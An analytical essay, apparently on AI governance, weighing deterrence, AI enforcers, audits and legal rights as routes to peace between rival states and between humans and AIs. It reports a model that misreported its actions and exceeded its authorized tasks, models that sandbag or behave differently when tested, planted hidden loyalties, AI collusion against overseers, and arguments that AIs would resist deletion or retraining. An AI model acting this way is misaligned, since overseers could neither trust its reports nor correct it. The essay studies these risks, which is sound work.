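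When the interviewer raised this objection, Kokotajlo answered that the punishment should also hurt the government that uses it, because otherwise countries would use it in trade disputes. A government would then destroy the data centers only to prevent something it feared even more, so the most frightening projects would be the least likely to go ahead. That is reasonable if governments judge the danger correctly. But Kokotajlo mainly worries that regulators will approve something dangerous, in which case nobody will threaten to destroy the data centers.

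Davidson suggests another solution, letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. Nobody could then count on a president being too afraid to order the attack. But this would bring back an AI enforcer, and both countries would have to trust it not to attack by mistake.

### Whether the two countries would sign

Even a country that wanted to slow AI down might hesitate to let its greatest rival cripple its economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, objects that Plan A specifies the final punishment in detail but offers no procedure for settling disputes before then. An agreement normally narrows what the parties can fight about, but Plan A leaves the leaders to bargain and threaten each other. In the comments, the poster adds that a country might use the punishment for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China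 depended less on AI than the United States did, for example, it might gain by destroying both countries' chips.

One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better institution. The author thought public research and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle disputes case by case. This is persuasive if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less so to a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is and sees obvious danger in the deal.

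The AI Futures Project puts the chance that its Plan A, or something like it, will be adopted at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it is adopted, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Larsen says the plan still needs equipment that would restrict data centers to running existing AIs, audits that protect privacy, better estimates of what secret projects could do, and a more serious study of how often international agreements collapse. The precedents Alexander gives are discouraging. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

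Larsen also leaves open whether the two countries should allow AI superweapons. Allowing them may start an arms race that could destroy the planet, but under a ban, a country that secretly builds one could gain an advantage.

Some of these problems would be smaller if the world had fewer chips. Davidson leans toward freezing chip production at first and letting software improve slowly, so that a breakdown would be less explosive. But software leaks to secret projects much more easily than chips do. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers produce only chips that run existing AIs and are of little use for training new ones. One of them explains the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The proposal would keep the stock of training chips from growing, but both governments would have to require it, and neither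 has yet agreed to slow AI through regulation.

### Making resources useless to an attacker

Deterrence can also work by leaving an attacker nothing worth taking. Omohundro, who wanted AIs to enforce social contracts among themselves, suggested a physical way to do this, called energy encryption. An agent would store its energy in a form that only someone with a secret key could use. For example, it could store the energy in a cloud of particles that seem to move at random. The owner could use the key to predict where each particle will be and capture its energy, while an attacker without the key would get little more than warm gas.

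Suppose an attacker must spend 30 units of energy to seize a store of 100. It gains 70 if it can use the whole store, but loses 10 if it can recover only 20. A defender that can limit the recovery to 20 can therefore make the attack a net loss, even if the defender is weaker than the attacker and wouldn't survive.

The scheme assumes that the defender can lock up most of what it owns. A commenter on the blog post *Energy encryption* asked Ralph Merkle, a pioneer of modern cryptography, about the idea. Merkle thought some energy could be stored this way, but an attacker could still collect the hydrogen atoms and use them for fusion. If that brought the amount the attacker could recover to 40, attacking would be worthwhile again.

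Attacks must also continue to require a lot of resources. If new weapons reduced the resources needed from 30 to 5, recovering 20 would be enough to make an attack worthwhile. The scheme also doesn't deter an agent that wants to eliminate a future competitor or that can extort the key. Where the scheme did work, it would also protect a power that tormented its own inhabitants, which is Yudkowsky's worry about a world where defense beats attack.

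### Reassuring a rival

A threat works better when the other side also believes it will be safe if it complies. Otherwise it may strike before its position gets worse. The leading state can offer some reassurance through demonstrated restraint, which means openly giving up an advantage it could have taken. For example, it might stop a training run it could have finished and let its rivals confirm that it had stopped.

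Restraint is evidence of peaceful intent only to the extent that an aggressor would be less likely to show it. Suppose state B thinks there is an even chance that state A is peaceful. If a peaceful A would certainly hold back, and an aggressive A would do so 40 percent of the time, then seeing A hold back should raise B's confidence that A is peaceful to about 71 percent. If an aggressive A would always hold back too, perhaps to put B off its guard, B learns nothing. So restraint has to involve giving up something that an aggressor would be less willing to give up. Even then, B learns only about A's present government, and the next one may have different aims.

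Slowing down first may put the leader at less of a disadvantage than it seems. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. This argument is weaker if China can now advance on its own.

Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, in which states would renounce war before superintelligent AI arrives. They fear that a state might use such an AI to conquer the world, or that the AI might go to war on its own behalf, and they think both are more likely while states still treat war as normal. Such a treaty could help states coordinate if they already want peace, but an aggressor gives up very little by signing. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced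 war as an instrument of national policy, and were waging wars of conquest within about a decade.

### Accidents, secrets and weak parties

A world that depends on threats has to avoid carrying them out by mistake. A 1 percent chance each year that a false alarm leads to an attack becomes a chance of about 39 percent over 50 years. The critic of Plan A points out that nuclear powers at least have radar that can detect missiles, whereas experts would have to agree on whether an AI project had become dangerous. Even missile detection is unreliable. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an intelligence explosion took only hours, an officer would have little time to make such a judgment.

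Private information is a problem for deterrence even when the AI systems work. A threat's power to deter depends on how much the government making it would sacrifice to carry it out, and every government has reason to exaggerate this. Public records of AI research can show what a company is training, but not whether a president would destroy half the economy to stop it. One side may therefore test the other's resolve and learn too late that the threat was serious. Deterrence also does not solve the commitment problem that a rapid shift in power creates.

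Deterrence protects only those who can hurt an attacker. Under Plan A, the United States and China could threaten each other's data centers. Alexander expects most other countries to take part as observers without a real vote, though they would receive access to AI and a share of the new wealth. Kokotajlo suggests that a country such as Mongolia might bargain for part ownership of the data centers it hosts, which would give it some leverage. A country that has no data centers and cannot damage anyone else's would have to rely on the goodwill of those that have them.

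## Can rivals verify what an AI enforcer will do?

Rivals may settle for deterrence only because they know of no enforcer they could both trust. People who favor an AI enforcer hope that rivals could check in advance what it would do, which nobody can do with a government or an international court. Such checks are possible for very simple programs.

### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a game submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself are in equilibrium. Neither player has to trust the other's promise to cooperate, because the code each program reads is the same code that will play.

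Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose both players submit a program that tells player 1 always to cooperate and player 2 to cheat half the time, and that cheats anyone who submits a different program. Player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 will still accept this, because any other program would get it at most 1. Programs that read each other's code can therefore make a very unequal deal as binding as a fair one.

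Programs that cooperate only when their texts match are fragile, because a single extra space makes them cheat each other. A program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) usually simulates the other program and copies its choice. Occasionally it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses mathematical proof to let programs with different code cooperate.

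One program of this second kind cheats unless it can find a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this if-then statement can also prove that both cooperate, which gives each copy the proof it needs. A cheater can't exploit them, because no valid proof shows that a cheater will cooperate.

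*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when programs learn less about each other. If each player can swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players cheat in the prisoner's dilemma. In simulations with eight programs, more openness generally led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger because they are concerned with AIs that collude against their overseers. Openness that let rivals' AIs keep a treaty could also let AI police collude.

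### Why a neural network is harder to read

Anyone can find the rule in Tennenholtz's program by reading it. In a neural network, behavior comes from billions of weights acting together on each input, and no single weight contains a rule such as "never favor B". An inspector can test the network on one situation, but there are far too many situations to test them all.

A proof could cover every situation, but proofs take a lot of work even for short programs. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of computer-checked code for their theory of programs that are often only a few lines long. AI agents wrote most of that code in about two months, so the work is getting easier. But nobody has proved that a large model will keep a treaty, and even stating precisely what such a proof would have to show is hard.

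Rivals can still compare weights to confirm that both are running the AI they approved, much as Tennenholtz's program compares text. But in the unequal deal above, both players submitted the same program, and it favored player 2. An AI enforcer could likewise favor B even if both countries run identical copies of it.

States could let a short, readable program make some decisions, such as releasing a payment once inspectors from both sides approve it. But a person or a large model would still have to judge questions like whether a cyberattack breached the treaty, and rivals can't determine by inspection how either will decide.

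### What the proposed checks could show

If rivals trained the enforcer together, each could examine the training data and keep the other from adding examples that taught favoritism. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, and often even then, while checks of the training data could pick out the planted examples. This is a good reason to prefer joint training to inspecting a finished system. But training can also produce goals that nobody intended, and both sides could watch the whole process without noticing them. The rivals would probably need AIs to read so much data, and they would have to check those AIs too.

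If rivals inspected each other's weights, each could confirm which system the other was using and study it in detail. But whoever sees the weights can copy them, so a country that agreed to inspection might be giving its rival its best AI.

Joint custody would keep either country from changing the enforcer after both had approved it. For example, they could encrypt its weights so that using or altering them would require a key from each country. No human institution can offer this assurance, since officials change their minds and governments replace them. But joint custody would also preserve any hidden fault, and either country could block a repair by withholding its key. If the enforcer kept learning, it would gradually become a different system from the one they had tested.

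Rivals can also test an AI in thousands of simulated crises, which they could not do with a court. If the AI handles 1,000 of them without a betrayal, the rivals can be 95 percent confident that it would betray them in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such crises. That may not be good enough, because at a rate of 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one betrayal in 300 real crises is about 59 percent.

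Real crises may also differ from the simulated ones. Rivals can't safely test what an AI does when it controls both armies, which is when a disloyal AI would have the most to gain by acting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites research reporting that leading models can sometimes tell they are being tested and behave differently. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to their theorem. An AI that can distinguish tests from real use can pass every test and still behave differently once deployed.

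Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it represents and why it acts as it does. In principle, this could reveal a goal that the AI never showed in a test. Current methods give only partial evidence, which an inspector has to know how to interpret.

### Audits for hidden goals

Researchers measure how well these checks work by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it rarely admitted to. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a country would fear in an enforcer. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

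The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using conversation alone and 58 percent with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

Interpretability tools helped in some cases. With one tool, the investigator found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But on the models that had learned to conceal their behavior best, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools. It sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. Checking a suspicion was easier than coming up with the right one, which is mildly encouraging for rival states because each already knows which loyalty it would be checking for.

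The investigator in these experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous for an auditor who has to advise a government on whether to disarm.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Rivals would worry about this because an enforcer might hide an ability to escape their control. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team spent up to 160 hours of work trying to identify them but classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three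 innocent models. Given up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

With so few models and one team of auditors, the experiment can't establish a general detection rate, but it does show that false alarms are a serious problem. If an audit flags nearly every model, rivals will reject a good enforcer along with the bad ones.

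Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, so auditors might not need to know which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that this may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The method also requires a task with a known correct answer, and no such answer would reveal a hidden loyalty.

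### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

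The tests found faults serious enough that a company gave up a product launch. But OpenAI still produced a model that behaved in ways it did not want, even though it had chosen the training data and had full access to the weights. Two countries that trained an enforcer together could have the same problem even if neither tried to sabotage it.

OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the deceptive behavior and to reward the correct behavior in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Such training might make a model more honest, or only better at passing these tests. Rivals would need tests that weren't used in the training to tell the difference.

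A model's behavior can also improve while becoming harder to verify. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, but found its written reasoning harder to monitor. A country that relied on reading an enforcer's reasoning might therefore find each new version harder to verify.

### Letting outsiders in

AI companies have recently begun to give outside evaluators much deeper access to their work. In October 2026 Anthropic let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use its internal systems with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. METR still can't see customer data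 or the models' architecture.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo, whose job is the closest to a treaty inspector's, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has six people for four months, and it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

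Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

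Even limited access can be useful. In a three-week pilot, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Rival states would want to verify such fixes themselves.

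Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* explains that AI companies already worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, but some of those secrets may also be relevant to how dangerous a model is. Competitors could get around this by sharing information with the same outsider instead of with each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which confidential information it could disclose.

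A similar body could inspect AIs for rival states, but the companies had much less at stake than states would. They took part voluntarily and could keep their secrets out of the public report. A country about to disarm would want its own experts on the inspection team, and its rival would suspect them of spying.

### How much checking is enough

The author of *Freeing Thucydides* replies that rivals don't need certainty, only enough confidence to make the deal better than the alternative. This is right in principle, and the example of the declining power gives an idea of how much is enough. State A had to be more than 81 percent sure that the enforcer would not secretly favor B. Suppose an audit catches some share of biased enforcers and never accuses a fair one. If the enforcer passes, A's confidence rises as follows:

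| Share of biased enforcers the audit catches | A's confidence if it began at 50% | A's confidence if it began at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (*AuditBench*, hardest models) | 56% | 75% |
| 35.5% (*AuditBench*, conversation alone) | 61% | 78% |
| 58% (*AuditBench*, best tool) | 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% |

If these rates carried over to real enforcers, the best tool would be enough to persuade a country that was already fairly confident, but not one that thought the odds were even. To persuade a country that started at even odds, an audit would have to catch about 78 percent of biased enforcers.

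False alarms would make verification harder. If an audit with the best tool's detection rate also flagged half of all fair enforcers, a clean result would raise A's confidence that the enforcer is fair from 50 percent to only 54 percent. A second audit would add nothing if it missed the same biased enforcers as the first, but two independent audits that each caught 58 percent of biased enforcers, with no false alarms, would raise A's confidence to 85 percent.

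How confident A must be also depends on what a faulty enforcer might do. The 81 percent threshold assumes that A would lose its share of the pie after one year. If A feared extinction instead, as in the story of Consensus-1, it might value failure at −50 rather than 0.6. With a successful deal still worth 6 and war still worth 5, A would need to be more than 98 percent sure. If A began 50 percent sure, the audit would have to catch about 98 percent of faulty enforcers. The reply is therefore much more persuasive for a biased enforcer than for one that might turn on everyone.

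Rivals are also better placed to find bias toward one country than a goal that neither wants. If B tampers with the enforcer, A's inspectors have a strong reason to look for it. Both countries would want to know about a goal that neither wants, but their inspectors may rely on the same methods and miss the same signs.

States would need less confidence in an enforcer that had less power. An AI that only inspected data centers could do much less harm than one that controlled both sides' armies. But it would provide less protection, and its good behavior would be weak evidence of how it would behave with more power.

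### Results that would settle the question

Larger blind audits would show rivals much more clearly how far to trust a clean result. To be 95 percent confident that their methods catch at least 78 percent of biased enforcers, auditors would have to identify 13 in a row. When extinction is possible, the methods need to catch at least 98 percent, and auditors would have to identify about 165 in a row. They would also have to clear nearly all the sound models mixed in with the biased ones. The faulty models should be as capable as the proposed enforcer, and people with a real interest in fooling the auditors should prepare them.

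Such contests can't easily cover goals that nobody planted, because nobody knows for certain what those goals are. Auditors could instead study a model's internal workings, predict what it will do in untested situations, and then run the model to check. If their predictions were accurate even for models whose ordinary test results had been misleading, rivals would have good reason to think they could verify an enforcer's goals.

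If faulty models kept passing audits by people with full access to their weights and training, or if detection rates fell as models became more capable, rivals could still confirm that nobody had altered the enforcer since they approved it, but they would not know whether they had been right to approve it.

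## Would an enforced peace protect the weaker parties?

An enforcer that passed every audit would still enforce only the terms the parties had agreed on, and those terms might leave the weaker parties with very little. Three kinds of weaker party are at risk. Small states could not win a war against a great power. Humans as a whole could become the weaker side if AIs surpass them. Some AIs, such as an old model whose owner would rather run a new one, will be less capable than others.

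### What a weak party can get by bargaining

The bargaining range contains every division that both sides prefer to war, but it does not predict which one they will choose. John Nash proposed that they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. If each side cares only about its average share, each gets what war would be worth to it plus half of what peace saves.

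If a strong party and a weak party have 100 to divide, and war would be worth 80 to the strong party and 5 to the weak one, peace saves 15. Splitting that 15 equally gives the strong party 87.5 and the weak party 12.5. If new weapons make conquest easier, so that war is worth 95 more to the strong party than to the weak one, the same rule cuts the weak party's share to 2.5.

| Situation | War is worth (strong, weak) | Peace saves | Peaceful shares |
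|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest is costly | 80, 5 | 15 | 87.5, 12.5 |
| Conquest is cheap | 95, 0 | 5 | 97.5, 2.5 |
| Conquest is cheap, but the weak party can destroy 10 before it loses | 85, 0 | 15 | 92.5, 7.5 |

An enforcer then makes the division permanent, so a party's share depends on when it signs. A weak party keeps 12.5 if it signs before conquest becomes easy, but 2.5 if it signs afterward, even if it would later have grown strong enough to demand more.

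A weak party can also get better terms if it is able to do damage. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest that humans might build a system to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. But a peace that disarmed everyone would remove this threat too, and the weak would then depend entirely on the enforcer. A less capable AI may have no damage to threaten, and it also has little to offer if a newer model can do its work.

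### Rules that the strong need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that the weak might do better if the strong could not easily treat them as a special case. He thinks it matters more that humans and AIs share a law both find acceptable than that AIs share human values, as many researchers want. He compares humans among much more capable robots to people choosing a foreign country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they care much more about whether their new neighbors respect property than about what those neighbors value. Hanson thinks that if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, humans could live comfortably on a small part of a vastly richer economy.

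In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that people don't rob retirees or the sick because such a robbery would be hard to organize, and the victims and their friends would hear of the plan and resist. Success would also make the next robbery easier to organize, so the robbers would have to worry about being robbed themselves. Hanson thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants AIs to live, work and trade with humans under the same institutions.

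The AI researcher Katja Grace examines the argument in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* and finds that much of it doesn't depend on human kindness. Suppose ten equally strong AIs hold 97 percent of all wealth and humans hold 3 percent. By seizing the humans' share, each AI would raise its own from 9.7 percent to 10 percent. Ignoring what an AI might gain from later seizures, this would not be worthwhile if the precedent added more than a 3 percent chance that the AI would later lose everything. That risk would not deter an AI that was sure it would always be among the robbers, but it would have to find enough others that were equally sure.

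Compassion may be part of why people don't rob the elderly, and AIs may not have any. Grace therefore suggests looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Societies often treat these groups terribly, but Grace has the impression, without extensive research, that the law still gives them some protection.

The argument is much weaker when a clear line separates the strong from the weak. If the ten AIs all expected to stop after robbing humans, the precedent might add only a 1 percent risk. Each AI's expected loss would then be 0.1, less than the 0.3 it gained. Each would also be more willing to join in because it would expect the others to. A reader of Hanson's post objected that genocide has been common over the past two centuries. Some of the victims had been well integrated, including German Jews, whom the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 set apart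 before the mass killing began.

Grace therefore opposes separate laws for humans and AIs, and hopes that many kinds of AI and human–AI mixtures will make the two groups harder to tell apart. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* gives similar advice. The danger for small states would be a treaty that gave great powers different rights from everyone else.

Hanson's argument also applies only if there are several strong parties and none can defeat the rest. A single AI with authority over all the others, such as the Sysop, would have no equals to make law with and no fear of becoming the next victim. The argument therefore supports a network of AIs that police one another but offers little reassurance about a single enforcer. Even in a network, three AIs that together held half of all power could conspire more easily than a million AIs with the same combined share.

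### Making peace pay

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think trade could protect both humans and AIs. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. An AI capable of resisting would have reason to do so. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

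Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the dilemma, because humans would lose whatever AIs gained from that right. If humans lost too much, or AIs expected them to withdraw the right later, both sides would face the dilemma again. A contract not to fight would not work either, since the winner of the war could destroy the court. An enforcer stronger than both sides could uphold such a contract, but Salib and Goldstein want a solution that works without one.

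One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. A person could then trade computing power with an AI for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal. If each side gains 3 units from every trade, 1,667 trades are worth more to it than the 5,000 units it could gain by attacking. Each deal is small enough to enforce, and a side that destroyed the other would lose the gains from all future trades.

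The conclusion depends on trade lasting long enough. Salib and Goldstein say that parties who discount the future will generally need more trades, but this is not always true. If each trade earns 3 and there is a 0.1 percent chance after each one that no more will follow, the expected total is only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. If each trade earns 10, the total rises to 10,000, and peace is better.

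Even then, each side has to trust the other not to attack first. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, a side should choose peace when it thinks the other is at least 17 percent likely to do the same, but that threshold rises to 50 percent if trade is worth only 6,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help build that trust by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both groups had something to sell, and neither could easily replace the other.

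Property rights also give an enforcer a way to punish an AI without destroying it, because an AI with savings can be fined. An AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does has nothing to lose. The same rights could protect less capable AIs, at least from anyone a court has power over. Salib and Goldstein would still withhold rights to privacy, copying and self-improvement, because an AI might use them to become too powerful to restrain. These limits are sensible, but they create the kind of legal distinction between humans and AIs that Grace wants to avoid.

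### When the weak have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein recognize that their argument fails if AIs no longer gain anything from humans. They hope comparative advantage will delay this, because AIs could gain from trading with humans even if AIs were better at every task. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

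Superhuman AIs might hire people for the same reason, but only if people don't use up what the AIs need most. Suppose computer chips are scarce. If repairing a server would take computing time worth 100 to an AI, and a person will do it for food and electricity worth 10, the AI should hire the person. But if energy is scarce, and keeping the person alive takes more energy than running a robot, the AI will use the robot, and it would also have reason to seize the power supply.

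Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade, not that wages will cover the cost of living or that the strong will pay for work they could force others to do. It also wouldn't restrain an AI that could do everything it wanted without human help and win a war while losing almost nothing.

Even useful trading partners can lose their property by legal means. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition targeted merchants suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. It seized all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. Portugal lost valuable trade, but the Inquisition kept the money, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

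Trade therefore protects the weak only if those who benefit from it can restrain those who would gain from seizing property. Such restraint is possible. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts without full political rights, and few governments tax such groups so heavily that these rights become worthless. An independent enforcer might help prevent seizures like those in Portugal, but it would make them easier if a body like the Inquisition controlled it.

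### Why humans and AIs might still fight

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is less hopeful than the trade argument alone would suggest. It considers AIs about as powerful as humanity and leaves out far stronger ones, because a bargaining model would not help explain their conflicts with humans, just as it does not help explain people stepping on anthills.

Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on AI tests don't show how likely either side is to win, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, because they doubt that AIs could ever be more than obedient tools. The two sides may then find no deal that both prefer to war, as in Fearon's account.

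Another problem is that AIs may gain strength quickly and in sudden jumps. Humans would then be a declining power with a reason to attack while they can still win, so AIs would need protection first and humans later. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch weakens an AI's position in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves weakens the human position in the same way.

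Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities or civilians. Suppose a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1, and that if only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. Without familiar limits that both sides recognize, each side may be less confident than that.

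An enforcer that could measure each side's strength and hold both to a bargain would address much of this. Goldstein's suggestions include better measurement, a cap on improvements in AI capabilities, and either citizenship for AIs or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Citizenship fits Hanson's advice to integrate AIs into society. A territory would provide a clear border for limiting a war, but it would also separate AIs from humans, which Hanson thinks makes violence more likely.

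Protecting one weak group can also endanger another. Goldstein imagines AIs paying for their own police to defend ordinary AIs against rogue humans and other AIs. Such a force might grow strong enough to resist a small state.

### Writing protection into the mandate

The most direct way to protect weaker parties is to make it part of the enforcer's job. Yudkowsky's Sysop and Omohundro's social contracts both include individual rights. Grace's *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* gives a reason to write such protections as simple rules. An outsider can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly find out whether its decisions about breaks were the best possible by an agreed set of values. Similarly, a small state could more easily check whether an enforcer had let someone take its land than whether the enforcer cared about small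 states.

But the strong party has to accept the enforcer's mandate. The enforcer can make promises reliable, but it doesn't make the strong party more generous. If war is worth 95 out of 100 to a purely selfish strong party, it will refuse any rule that guarantees the weak party more than 5.

Parties may agree to more protection for the weak if they don't yet know who will be strong. Suppose two states each have an even chance of ending up with 97.5 or 2.5. A rule that guarantees the loser 20 and leaves the winner 80 would keep each state's average at 50 and remove much of the risk, so cautious states would both prefer it. The idea that today's strong may be tomorrow's weak is most useful here, because the states only have to be unsure of the outcome when they sign, and the strong one doesn't have to stay afraid afterwards. Once one state is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

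Early agreement does less for parties that take no part in the talks. Two great powers might insure each other against losing a race and leave small states with nothing. Less capable AIs would probably have no representative, so they would be protected only if someone else wanted them to be.

### Losing influence without a war

A rule against violence and theft may still not be enough to protect humans. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AIs did the work, companies would need fewer employees, and people would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

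This could happen without any AI seizing power. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and the winners could use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about evolution, in which minds that spend everything on growth outnumber the rest. An enforcer that only prevented attacks would let this process continue, and might even punish people who tried to stop it by force.

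Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, one of which is relative disempowerment, where humans are rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own 10 percent, and human wealth grows by 3 percent a year while AI wealth grows by 10 percent. After a century without any theft, humans are 19 times richer but own only about 1 percent of the total.

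In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford what they need. If the price of land in this example rose as fast as total wealth, humans could afford only about 1.4 percent as much land as they could at the start. Hanson's retirees would then be unable to afford a place to live, despite their large income. The same could happen with energy or raw materials.

The example assumes that AIs own wealth. If people owned all the companies that AIs ran, human wealth would grow at the faster rate, although a few owners might hold most of it. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would let AIs accumulate their own wealth, so a reform that made war less likely could also speed up humans' relative disempowerment. Governments could tax that wealth, but taxing it too heavily would give AIs less reason to keep the peace.

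There are several possible replies to Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long pause would weaken them. Comparative advantage could keep some human work valuable. A binding agreement could also slow the competition that drives the process. For example, if every country had to give its citizens a fixed share of the income from AI, no country would fall behind by doing so. This last reply is the strongest because an enforcer would make such an agreement binding.

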